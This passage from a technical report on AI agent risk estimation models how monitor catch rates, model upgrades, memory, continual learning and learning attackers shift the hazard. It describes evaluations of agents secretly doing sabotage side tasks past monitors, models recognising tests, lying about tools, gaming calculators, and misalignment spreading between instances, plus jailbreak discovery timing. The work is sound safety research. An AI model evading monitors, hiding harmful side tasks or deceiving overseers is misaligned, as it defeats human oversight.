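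The 27% and 65% are shares of monthly downloads, not of tools published or of actual use by agents. Only 36% of published tools were action tools. Stein had download figures for 3,854 servers and treated each installation as one use of every tool on the server. A server with nine action tools and one reading tool therefore added nine action uses per download, even if the agent used only the reading tool. Download counts also omit many servers that run remotely, and Stein warns that they may mostly show what developers are trying out.

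Descriptions of this research can easily leave out these details. *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of it, specifies downloads, although it gives the starting share as 24%. But Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, write of action tools "that agents use" and don't mention downloads.

Fewer figures are available for actual tool calls. The software company Atlassian reports that nearly a third of the tool calls on its own server write data, but this covers only one vendor's product. Cohere (2026) counted 696,291 tools in public listings in May 2026 and describes this as a measure of what is available. It searched seven directories, so the difference between its total and Stein's lower one does not show three months of growth. This evidence does not justify multiplying an opportunity count by 65/27, but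 the trend is a good reason for an operator to check the agent's own logs.

Developers' own usage data is closer to what an operator needs. Johnston and colleagues sampled 0.1% of the individual Codex accounts whose owners allow training on their data and had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. In its two studies of Claude Code, Anthropic used models to classify sessions and measured how long each turn lasted, where a turn is the work between a user's prompt and the agent's next stop.

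| Measure | Earlier value | Later value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex users with at least one request worth an hour or more of human work | 35.4% (December 2025) | 70.2% (May 2026) | Johnston and colleagues |
| Codex users with at least one request worth eight hours or more | 2.1% (December 2025) | 25.6% (May 2026) | Johnston and colleagues |
| Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code | 33% (October 2025) | 19% (April 2026) | Anthropic |
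| Claude Code sessions spent operating software | 14% (October 2025) | 21% (April 2026) | Anthropic |
| Claude Code sessions spent on writing and data analysis | About 10% (October 2025) | About 20% (April 2026) | Anthropic |
| Length of a Claude Code turn at the 99.9th percentile | Under 25 minutes (October 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) | Anthropic |

The Codex figures are shares of users, which can rise even if requests don't get longer. If 2% of requests are long, someone who sends ten has an 18% chance of sending at least one long request, and someone who sends 50 has a 64% chance. So some of the rise may come from people using Codex more. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) calls the time estimates "directional rather than exact".

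The shift from fixing code to operating software probably matters more for risk than the percentages suggest, because operating software includes deploying and configuring it, often on live systems. But both Claude Code studies cover only interactive sessions, and Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity.

Average task length can stay flat while the longest tasks grow. The longest Claude Code turns nearly doubled in length, but the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled. Anthropic suggests that the new users may have changed the mix of tasks, and that people may also have returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

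Supervision also changes as people gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they are still monitoring it. If an operator's staff are all new to an agent, their supervision will probably change over the year even if the agent stays the same.

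Some changes in the task mix are seasonal. Anthropic's Economic Index report for June (2026) found that tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. An operator who fitted a trend to data from March and April would forecast growth that disappears within days. Comparing the same weekdays and the same season avoids most of this error, but requires a year of data.

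None of these studies tracks how many seriously risky actions agents take over time. The 0.8% figure for actions that appeared irreversible is a single measurement of one company's traffic, so operators have no published growth rate to use for n(t).

### Adjusting the catch rate for a new task mix

A change in the task mix can also lower the catch rate. Suppose a monitor catches 98% of attempts in routine tasks and 80% in complex ones, where a harmful step is easier to hide among ordinary ones. If 10% of attempts occur in complex tasks, the overall catch rate is

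0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 80% = 96.2%.

If that share grows to 40%, the catch rate becomes

0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 80% = 90.8%.

The miss rate rises 2.4-fold, from 3.8% to 9.2%, and the hazard rises by the same factor if nothing else changes. The monitor is the same, and a new test on either kind of task would give the same result as before. An evaluator can correct the miss rate without new tests by reweighting the original results, if they were recorded separately for each kind of task.

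The catch rate is a proportion of attempts, so the weights must be shares of attempts. Suppose complex tasks are 10% of all tasks, but attempts are four times as frequent in them as in routine tasks. There are then 40 attempts in complex tasks for every 90 in routine ones, so complex tasks account for 31% of attempts. The true catch rate is 92.5%, but an evaluator who used task shares would report 96.2%, which implies a miss rate of 3.8% instead of 7.5%.

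Reweighting the catch rate also leaves out any change in the number of attempts. If complex tasks grow from 10% to 40% of a constant total in this example, the miss rate doubles from 7.5% to 15.1%. But attempts also increase by 69%, because they are more common on complex tasks, so the number of missed attempts rises 3.4-fold. Calculating a separate hazard for each kind of task and adding them up is safer, and also allows the attack success rate to differ between them.

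The share of attempts that occur in complex tasks is hard to measure because attempts are rare. At one attempt a month, a year's record might show 12, four of them in complex tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the complex share then runs from about 10% to 65%. If the monitor catches 98% of attempts in routine tasks and 80% in complex ones, that range puts the overall catch rate anywhere between 96.2% and 86.3%. Records of caught attempts also overrepresent the tasks that the monitor handles well. If a log shows 98 caught attempts in routine tasks and 80 in complex ones, dividing each count by its catch rate gives 100 attempts of each kind. Complex tasks then account for 50% of attempts, compared with 45% in the log.

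The tasks within a category can also change. Among Codex users who sent any request worth at least an hour of work, the share who also sent one worth at least eight hours rose from about 6% to 36% in five months. If the monitor does worse on the longest jobs, an 80% catch rate measured on last year's complex tasks is too high for this year's, and reweighting the categories won't correct it. Reweighting is also accurate only if the monitor has not become less effective.

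There is no catch rate to reweight if nobody has evaluated a kind of work. An evaluation that covered only coding, for example, would provide no catch rate for drafting memos or analysing spreadsheets. This is a practical problem because agents spread into new work quickly. OpenAI reports that Codex, which began as a coding tool, had 137 times as many individual non-developer users in early June 2026 as in August 2025.

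Suppose 10% of attempts occur in new work on which the monitor hasn't been tested. The rest divide 60 to 40 between routine tasks, where the monitor catches 98% of attempts, and complex tasks, where it catches 80%. The tested work contributes 0.54 × 98% + 0.36 × 80% = 81.7 percentage points to the overall catch rate. The new work could add between 0 and 10 points, so the overall miss rate is between 8.3% and 18.3%. Dropping the new work and rescaling the other weights gives 9.2%, which assumes that the monitor does as well on the new work as on the rest. Until someone tests the monitor on the new work, the operator can either keep the agent off it or use 18.3% in the estimate.

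## Re-estimating when the agent itself changes

An evaluator can reweight old test results for a new task mix only if the deployed agent is still the one that produced them. Over a year, operators often replace the model inside the agent, rewrite its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any user's request) or connect it to a new tool. Any of these changes can alter every parameter in the hazard at once, so the evaluator should treat each one as a possible step change in the hazard.

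Suppose a company moves its agent to a more capable model. Employees give it longer tasks, which raises the opportunity count. Different training may make it more or less likely to try to break rules, which changes the attempt rate. It may resist instructions that outsiders plant in web pages but carry out its own harmful actions more competently, so the attack success rate could rise or fall. A monitor designed around the old model's behavior may also miss more harmful actions. As with the drifting parameters, modest rises in several factors can multiply into a large rise in the hazard.

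The direction of the change is hard to guess, because the same upgrade can raise the risk in one configuration and lower it in another. Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report (2025) describes a test called SHADE-Arena, in which an agent does an ordinary job while secretly pursuing a harmful side task, and a second model watches for suspicious behavior. The agent succeeds if it finishes the side task without arousing suspicion, so the score is close to the attack success rate multiplied by the miss rate. When the agents could think in a hidden scratchpad, success rose from 16% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 26% for its successor, Claude Opus 4. When the watching model could read their reasoning, success fell from 11% to zero, because Opus 4 kept mentioning the side task there despite instructions not to.

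### Which old evidence carries over

A change of model and a change of tools spoil different parts of the evidence.

| Evidence from before the change | With a new model | With a new tool |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the tasks people requested | Useful until people change what they ask for | Needs a recount, because harmless tasks may have become risky |
| Number of attacks by outsiders | Useful until attackers react | Leaves out attacks that arrive through the tool |
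| How often the agent itself tried something harmful | Weak, because training can change this | Covers only the old tools |
| How often test attacks succeeded | Weak, but the evaluator can rerun the same attacks | Covers only the old tools |

A new system prompt may change how the agent behaves, even though the model and its tools stay the same. The evaluator should rerun the behavioural tests but can keep most of the other results.

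An operator who rents a model from another company may not know when it changed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that developers disclose little about when they update their models. Unless the contract fixes the version, an update can therefore change the agent's risk abruptly on a date the operator doesn't know.

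A developer can also state in advance which later models an assessment will cover. Anthropic's pilot report, which judges the risk that misaligned actions by Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe, lists 13 claims on which its conclusion depends. For each claim it gives an example of a circumstance that would put the claim in doubt. They include:

- Anthropic deploys a newly fine-tuned model widely without a new alignment audit. Small "patches" are exempt if they use less than 5% of the earlier model's fine-tuning compute and Anthropic expects no effect on alignment.
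- A model has at least five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as the last covered model, or a comparable jump in pretraining.
- A new method brings a model's failure rate on any of the sabotage tests below half of Opus 4's, and the gain looks genuine.
- A model's reasoning improves on Opus 4's by as much as the best models improved in three months of early 2025.
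- In a setting where sabotage is possible, fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model is doing.

The condition about staff concerns the deployment, so a model can lose its coverage without changing at all.

Claude Opus 4.1 met the conditions. Anthropic ran a lighter audit on it, found no major new reasons for concern, and recorded that the release made no difference to six of the 13 claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not meet the conditions. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, and both models were more likely to notice when they were being tested, so Anthropic judged that the assessment would need at least minor revisions to cover them. The report's evidence runs to 20 August 2025, but Anthropic had already released both models by the time it finalised the report on 26 October.

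A developer can use conditions like these to decide when to reopen an assessment, but not to measure how far the risk has moved. Anthropic had no agreed numerical risk estimate for Opus 4 that it could adjust. The compute limit for patches is also a rough guide, since Anthropic warns that small amounts of fine-tuning can significantly affect alignment. The fivefold limit applies to each step separately. Three successive models, each with four times the reinforcement learning of the one before, would all pass it, although the third would have 64 times as much as Opus 4. Anthropic would have to catch this cumulative increase through the conditions that compare a model directly with Opus 4.

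By April 2026 the argument from continuity had weakened. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, which was a bigger advance over its predecessor than earlier releases had been over theirs, so Anthropic gave less weight to its good experience with past models. It called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, yet rated the risk higher than before because the model was more capable and worked more independently. A lower attempt rate doesn't reduce the hazard if the other factors rise faster.

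Anthropic also names the remaining risk that, even without a new model, heavy use of a new scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) might bring out behaviour nobody had seen before.

### When the new agent is probably better

Companies usually replace a model with one they believe is better. Even so, using the old model's record as the estimate for the new one may be less cautious than it seems. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) find that this approach can be too optimistic for safety software, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system.

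The result concerns the probability that a system fails when called on to act. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is the share of opportunities in which the agent itself tries something harmful. Attempts by outsiders fit less well because the result assumes that the environment stays the same.

Suppose an evaluator knows that the old agent's rate was 1 in 1,000 and is 90% confident that the new agent is no worse. If that belief is right, the new rate is at most 0.001. If it is wrong, nothing in the evaluator's evidence limits how bad the new agent could be, and in the worst case it tries something harmful every time. The worst-case expected rate is

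0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009,

or about one opportunity in ten. For an old rate *p* and confidence *c*, the general formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*. In the example agent, this would raise the hazard from 0.01 to about one serious harm a month. Nobody would expect a new model to be that bad, but "probably no worse" does not exclude it. The evaluator needs separate evidence about how bad the new agent would be if the belief were wrong.

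Tests of the new agent supply this evidence quickly. Littlewood and colleagues consider an evaluator who is 99% sure that the old system's failure rate was no higher than 0.1% and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. The new system's worst-case expected failure rate is 11.1% before any tests, 0.5% after ten tests without a failure and 0.104% after 1,000. Further tests cannot bring it below 0.1%, because the evaluator claimed only that the old rate was no higher than that. The calculation assumes that the tests represent real use, which is doubtful for a model that can recognise a test.

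The old agent's record isn't necessarily a cautious starting point, even if the evaluator is certain that the new agent is no worse. Suppose the old agent was equally likely to be good, attempting harm at a rate of 1 in 10,000, or bad, at a rate of 1 in 100. The evaluator gives the new agent the same odds, then runs 300 tests and sees no harmful attempts. A bad agent would pass all 300 only 5% of the time, so the evaluator can almost rule it out, and the expected rate falls to 5.8 in 10,000.

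But suppose the upgrade leaves a good agent as it was and improves a bad one to 1 in 300. The improved bad agent passes all the tests 37% of the time, so it remains a serious possibility, and the expected failure rate is 9.9 in 10,000. The evaluator's shortcut understates this rate by about 40%, even though the new agent is never worse than the old one, because the upgrade removed failures that testing would have exposed and left ones that testing would often miss. In one of the paper's examples, with an average old rate of about 1 in 1,000 and 100,000 failure-free tests, the worst case is 2.6 in 100,000, about three times the shortcut's estimate.

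Doubt about the improvement can also increase the number of tests needed. In another example, with 90% confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one, it takes 100,000 failure-free tests to support an expected failure rate of 1.14 in 10,000. Under a standard formula that ignores the old system, 40,394 tests are enough for 99% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. The comparison is loose because an expected rate and a confidence limit are different claims, but it suggests that an old record can add very little when the link to the new system is uncertain.

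How much confidence is reasonable depends on the kind of change. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) compares several kinds. Adding an independent safety check to an unchanged system gives very strong grounds for confidence, because the new system should fail only where the old one already failed. After a bug fix, confidence should reflect how often similar fixes have made things worse. Retraining a model is at best closer to a bug fix, since it can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

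Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard, past experience counts only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions. Salako and colleagues consider this too strict because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. That claim comes from conventional engineering and may not hold for AI models.

### Forecasting a new model's behaviour from old conversations

Old conversations remain useful after a model change even though the old answers don't, because an evaluator can replay them to the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this on ChatGPT in a study that OpenAI published in June 2026. The method has five steps:

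1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another model grade the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour, and use the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare.

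The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. The sample left out Enterprise accounts, software built on OpenAI's models, the Codex agent and any conversation with an attached file.

The main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The team registered forecasts before release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered new forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Nobody could fit the forecasts to the results, but the final versions do date from after the release. These are some of the rates per 100,000 turns (here, single replies):

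| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds because some behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, so any method that ranks them roughly right will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

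The study's formal comparison supports this. Simulation was more accurate than the old rates for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It did best where rates had changed, with the smaller error for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine steadier ones. It forecast almost exactly the threefold rise in lying about tools, which an evaluator who reused the old rate would have missed.

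Simulation also predicted the direction of change better than one of OpenAI's usual methods, which tests models on prompts that have caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the usual method did so 7 times.

The simulation's worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a large fall to 1.7 per 100,000 turns, but the rate tripled to 35.2. An error of this size in an attempt rate would make the estimated hazard about 21 times too low, even if every other parameter were exact.

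To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to the model. A faithful simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but the replay did not do so for the behaviours with the largest errors. If it had been perfectly faithful, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the main fault was running the model through different software from the live product, and has since corrected this.

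Fidelity is harder for agents, because their next step depends on files, websites and other things outside the conversation. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harms the evaluator wants to forecast. In a further experiment with about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, another model therefore simulated the tools' responses. That model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, past tool responses and read-only network services.

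A judging model then tried to pick the real session from each pair of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated session in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator lacked those aids and in 49.5% when it had all of them. Guessing would give 50%. These results suggest that the simulated sessions are realistic. The study also includes forecasts for GPT-5.5 in this setting, but it does not compare them with what GPT-5.5 went on to do, so their accuracy has not yet been shown.

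The study's figures also show how often a new model is worse than the old one. For nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, the actual rate rose in 14 of 27 cases. Some rises were tiny, and changes in what users asked for may explain others. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious level of confidence that a bug fix has not made software worse. For a new GPT-5 model, 50% would have been about right rather than cautious.

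The method cannot directly measure very rare harms. The example agent makes one attempt per 100,000 tasks, so a replay of 100,000 tasks would have a 37% chance of containing no attempts. Replayed conversations have a clear advantage over standard tests because models seldom recognise them as tests. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from standard evaluations.

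The GPT-5.4 measurements cover only days 7 to 21 after release, and they come from chat, not from agents doing long jobs. They therefore give operators no direct evidence of an agent's attempt rate in month nine.

Rates may well keep moving after those first weeks. For earlier models, the team found that the median variation was larger within a release than between releases, although the biggest changes came between releases. OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during these periods, so the comparison does not separate drift from deliberate adjustments. Sampling noise probably contributes too. The GPT-5 sample had about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or some 14,000 a week, so a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear only once or twice a week. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a parameter stays constant within a release.

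Old conversations seem to lose their value for forecasting fairly slowly. When Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent OpenAI traffic. WildChat's users and models also differed from those of ChatGPT in 2026, so the gap does not measure age alone. The old chats still helped to predict current behaviour, which is a good reason to keep test inputs after discarding the results.

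### Change without a new release

An agent can change while its version, prompt and tools stay the same. It can build up a memory, its model can learn during use, or its instances (separate copies running at the same time) can influence one another. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its past models had shown no major safety-relevant change in behaviour between internal testing and high-stakes external use. It based this conclusion on monitoring and user reports, which could miss a gradual rise in a rare behaviour.

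**Memory** changes what the model reads but not its weights, the numbers set in training. Suppose an agent once noted that a manager had waived the second signature on a payment. The agent may then skip the signature in every later session where it reads the note, so its attempt rate jumps on the day it wrote the note. An evaluation with an empty memory would not detect this. The operator can measure the effect of the agent's stored memory by running the same tests with the current memory and with an empty one. A harmful note is also easy to delete once someone finds it. None of the studies above measures how much months of memory change an agent's attempt rate.

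**Continual learning** would change a model's weights as it works. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the danger with an imagined coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Many people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant learns to comply when users object. If it refused 99% of harmful requests at release and 97% six months later, the share it complied with would triple. It might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them.

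These scenarios are predictions. In January 2026 the Initiative wrote that continual learning was not yet in use at scale in the most advanced models. It proposes limits on how far a model may drift from its evaluated state, with the model re-evaluated automatically if it exceeds them, but says that such tools are not fully developed. Constant testing may not be enough either, because the model could learn from the tests.

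**Spread between instances** appears to have happened at least once in a real deployment. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* cites a period when Grok, xAI's chatbot, often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Redwood describes this as a stray trait that spread during deployment through instances' posts. The post gives no rate and does not rule out other contributing causes, such as a change in Grok's instructions.

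Redwood's larger concern is that an instance might adopt a dangerous long-term goal in some rare situation and pass it to other instances through shared code, memory files or altered system prompts. Redwood considers this the most plausible near-term route to consistently hostile AI behaviour, but still quite unlikely with current models, which are poor at stealth and long-term planning.

Tests that run each instance alone measure how often misbehaviour starts, but not how far it spreads. If misbehaviour started in 1 session in 10,000 and each affected session influenced 0.9 others on average, it would reach 10 sessions in 10,000, by the same calculation as for copied attacks. If each affected session influenced one or more others on average, the misbehaviour would keep spreading until something stopped it.

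Anthropic argues that spread would be hard to hide in its own deployment of Mythos Preview. Instances communicate mostly through text that monitors or employees can read, so someone would probably notice an unusual message that reached hundreds of instances over a few days. This is less reassuring if instances find other channels, as they did in all seven multi-agent incidents in Bouke's audit. Redwood Research largely agrees with Anthropic's assessment for Mythos Preview but expects the argument to fail as models get better at planning and concealment. It also doubts that a clean record will be much evidence about the next model, since greater capability would make the spread possible. An evaluator can get some direct evidence by testing instances in groups, with the shared files and message channels they will have in deployment.

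## Allowing for attackers who learn

Even if the agent, its tools and its work stay the same, outsiders can get better at attacking it. An attack success rate depends on which attacks the evaluator used, how much effort went into them and when the test took place. If the evaluator repeats the same 200 attacks every month against an unchanged agent, the result will barely change. Real attackers drop what fails, buy better tools and copy what works for others. They can also wait until they have an attack that works, whereas the evaluator tests on a schedule.

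### A model of discovery and patching

Suppose 5% of attempts normally succeed. From time to time somebody discovers a much better attack, and 60% of attempts then succeed until the operator patches the weakness. A discovery comes on average 60 days after the last patch, and the next patch follows 15 days later on average. The system is therefore exposed for 15 days in every 75:

exposed share = 15 / (60 + 15) = 20%.

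If attempts arrive evenly over time, the average success rate is

0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 5% = 16%.

An evaluator who tests during a protected spell will measure 5%, which is correct for that day but less than a third of the long-run average. A test on a random date has an 80% chance of falling in a protected spell. The chance is higher before release, because few outsiders have had access to the system.

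The 20% depends only on the two average times, however much individual cases vary. How soon it applies depends on the pattern of discoveries and patches. If both happen at constant daily rates, the probability that the system is exposed *t* days after a patch is

0.20 × (1 − exp(−t/12)),

where 1/12 is the sum of the two daily rates, 1/60 and 1/15. The probability is 12.6% after 12 days and 18.4% after 30, so a success rate from release day can be out of date within a month.

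The 15 days are counted from when attackers discover the attack, but the operator may not learn of it for some time. If the operator takes 45 days to notice the attack and 15 more to fix it, the system is exposed half the time and the average success rate is 32.5%. Cutting the repair time from 15 days to one would then still leave the system exposed 43% of the time.

### When attackers choose their moment

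The 16% estimate is based on the assumption that attackers ignore whether the system is exposed. The table shows results without this assumption, using the same one attempt a month and 95% catch rate as the earlier example.

| When attempts happen | Share made while exposed | Average success rate | Expected harms a year | Twelve-month risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in protected spells, as in the evaluation | 0% | 5% | 0.030 | 3.0% |
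| Evenly over time | 20% | 16% | 0.096 | 9.2% |
| Three times as often while exposed | 43% | 28.6% | 0.171 | 15.8% |
| Only while exposed | 100% | 60% | 0.360 | 30.2% |

The total number of attempts is the same in every row, so timing alone raises the expected harm twelvefold. The risks are slightly too high because the exponential formula is applied to an average count. The last row is realistic for whoever discovered the attack, since that person knows it works, but others have to hear about it first.

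News of a weakness can also attract new attackers. If attempts triple during exposed spells and stay the same at other times, total attempts rise by 40%, and the hazard is 2.5 times its value with even timing. The catch rate may fall in the same spells if the new attack also evades the monitor.

In ordinary software, attackers have both used flaws secretly before publication and rushed to use them afterwards. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) reviews a study by Bilge and Dumitraş of 18 flaws that attackers used before disclosure. Attacks rose by up to five orders of magnitude after disclosure. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022), which covers flaws used by advanced, often state-linked groups, found that roughly 40% were first used before publication and another 27% within a month after it.

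The timing of attacks varies a lot between targets. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examined flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, including those in products from the firms in Project Glasswing, a cyber-defence project that uses frontier AI. Of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, 57% were already being exploited when they were published. In one comparison group the share was 25%, and the first evidence of exploitation came a median of 175 days after publication. An operator therefore can't safely rely on a general figure for when attackers will act.

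### How long exposure lasts

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy looked for exploitation and patch dates for 3,758 exploited flaws and found a dated patch for only 15.7% of them. In 59 cases, the patch evidence clearly came after the exploitation evidence, by a median of 7.6 days. In 50 of those 59, the exploitation date is the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and attackers had probably started earlier, so the 7.6-day median doesn't show that 15 days is pessimistic. In the five cases where somebody had observed the exploitation first-hand, the median was 22.7 days.

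The model also needs the mean duration, which a few slow patches can push far above the median. If nine patches take five days each and a tenth takes 105, the median is five days and the mean is 15. Three of the 59 gaps lasted more than 90 days, and the longest lasted 489. In Bilge and Dumitraş's 18 cases, attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. The software evidence therefore leaves a wide range for the model's average success rate, which would be 11% with a mean of 7.6 days and 51% with a mean of 312 days.

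Patches also fail. *Talos* (2017), a study of security workarounds, found nine flaws that took developers two to six attempts to patch correctly. If a third of patches fail and each new attempt takes 15 more days, exposure lasts 22.5 days on average and the attack success rate rises from 16% to 20%.

An AI developer can sometimes respond much faster, because it runs the model itself and doesn't have to wait for customers to install updates. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on newly identified attacks. With a one-day exposure, the average success rate would be only 5.9%. But the developer can retrain only on attacks that its filters flag or that somebody reports or publishes.

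### How quickly attackers find a way in

The model so far uses the same average discovery time after every patch. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) gives a reason to doubt this. The study covered 700 releases of 38 widely used software packages and measured the time from release to the first publicly reported exploitable flaw, and from the first flaw to the second.

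The median time to the first flaw was 110 days. In 62% of releases, the first flaw took longer to find than the second did after it, and the median ratio of the two times was 1.54. If flaws were found at a constant rate, these two figures would be about 50% and 1. Clark and colleagues call the early quiet period a honeymoon and attribute it mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with the software. Of the first flaws found, 77% also affected earlier versions, so those flaws were not simply easy mistakes in new code.

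If the average gap in the example shrank by the same factor, from 60 days to 39, the exposed share would rise from 20% to 28%, and the average success rate would rise to 20%. An evaluator who measured the discovery rate during the honeymoon would miss this rise.

The study uses the dates of public reports, which may come well before or after the first attack. The releases are also not fully independent, since one flaw in shared code can be the first flaw in several of them. The honeymoon disappeared when Clark and colleagues accounted for releases that shipped with an already known flaw, with the median time to the first flaw falling to 83 days and the ratio to 1.0. An agent may likewise get no honeymoon from a new model if attacks on the old model still work.

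The best-known measurement for AI safeguards comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of bypassing a model's safeguards that work across many harmful requests. Finding one took 10 minutes of expert time on one leading system and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, on another released six months later. AISI says only that these were two leading systems, so they may come from different developers, although the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as one "between model generations".

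In the model, this is a change in discovery time. AISI reports that the two attacks performed similarly once found, so the success rate while exposed hardly changed. To convert expert hours into days, an evaluator also needs to know how much time attackers spend searching. If attackers together spent one expert hour a week, they would find an attack that takes ten minutes of expert work in about a day, and one that takes seven hours in 49 days. If each patch took 15 days, the exposed share would fall from 93% to 23%. If attackers then searched ten times as much, they would find the seven-hour attack in about five days, and the exposed share would rise to 75%.

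The 40-fold figure also compares two different tasks, since the first system was broken through a publicly known weakness and the second required a new attack. Once somebody publishes that attack, the next person may need only minutes to break the second system.

The result covers only requests for help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI found much less progress elsewhere. It has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work developers do on their defences. In February 2026 it announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so expert hours may become a poor measure of how hard these systems are to attack.

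### More compute and better tools

Attackers can also raise their success rate by devoting more resources to each target. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an AI hacking agent extra compute and let it improve without outside help. Eight GPU-hours, a very small amount of compute, raised its success rate on 36 security exercises by more than 40% relative to the starting rate. The exercises come from a competition for high-school students, and they measure how well an agent attacks other systems, not how well attacks work against an agent's own safeguards. The study is therefore evidence that attackers' tools can improve with little compute after an assessment, but it gives no growth rate for s(t).

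Better software around a model has a similar effect. After AISI spent two weeks improving its own test agent, the agent reached the same 25% success rate on cyber tasks as before with about 13% of the tokens (the units of text a model processes). An attacker with a fixed budget could then make nearly eight times as many tries.

Extra tries help less and less. Wei and colleagues cite a curve that often fits repeated attempts by AI models, which can be written as

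ln(1/s) = c × k^(−b),

where *s* is the success rate after *k* tries, and *c* and *b* are positive constants. With illustrative values of c = 1.61 and b = 0.3, success is 20% after one try, 45% after ten and 67% after 100. If tries were independent, ten would already give 89%, but some targets resist every try. An evaluator who tests at several budgets can fit such a curve and read off the success rate for a richer attacker, although nobody has shown that it holds for attacks on deployed agents.

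The curve applies only where the attacker can start over after each failure. Wei and colleagues contrast this with targets that keep track of past attempts, such as a login page that locks an account. Blocking an account after a few failures therefore limits how much an attacker can gain from extra compute.

The evaluator should count ten tries either as ten attempts or as one attempt with a higher success rate. Doing both would count the extra effort twice.

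### Turning evasion time into risk

Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could factor the time needed to evade safeguards into a risk estimate. Their safety case concerns people with little expertise who use an AI assistant to help cause large-scale harm. They define an "attempt" as a whole project lasting more than two weeks. Members of a red team play the attackers and try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, while the developer records how long each member spends evading the safeguards.

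An "uplift model" then compares the risk with and without the assistant. In each case,

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the expected damage from a success, *p(t)* the probability of success after spending time *t*, and *f(t)* the distribution of how long people are willing to spend. Safeguards enter as a delay. If someone makes *Q* requests a day and needs *E(r)* days to evade the safeguards for *r* requests, then

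p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q).

Suppose ten people a year start a project, and each has a 20% chance of success if they finish it. The project needs 60 requests to the assistant. Without safeguards, this takes 30 days at two requests a day. Evading the safeguards adds 90 days. Without the assistant, the project takes 200 days. These numbers, and the shares of people who would persist, are illustrative.

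| Situation | Days needed | Share who would persist | Successes a year | Uplift |
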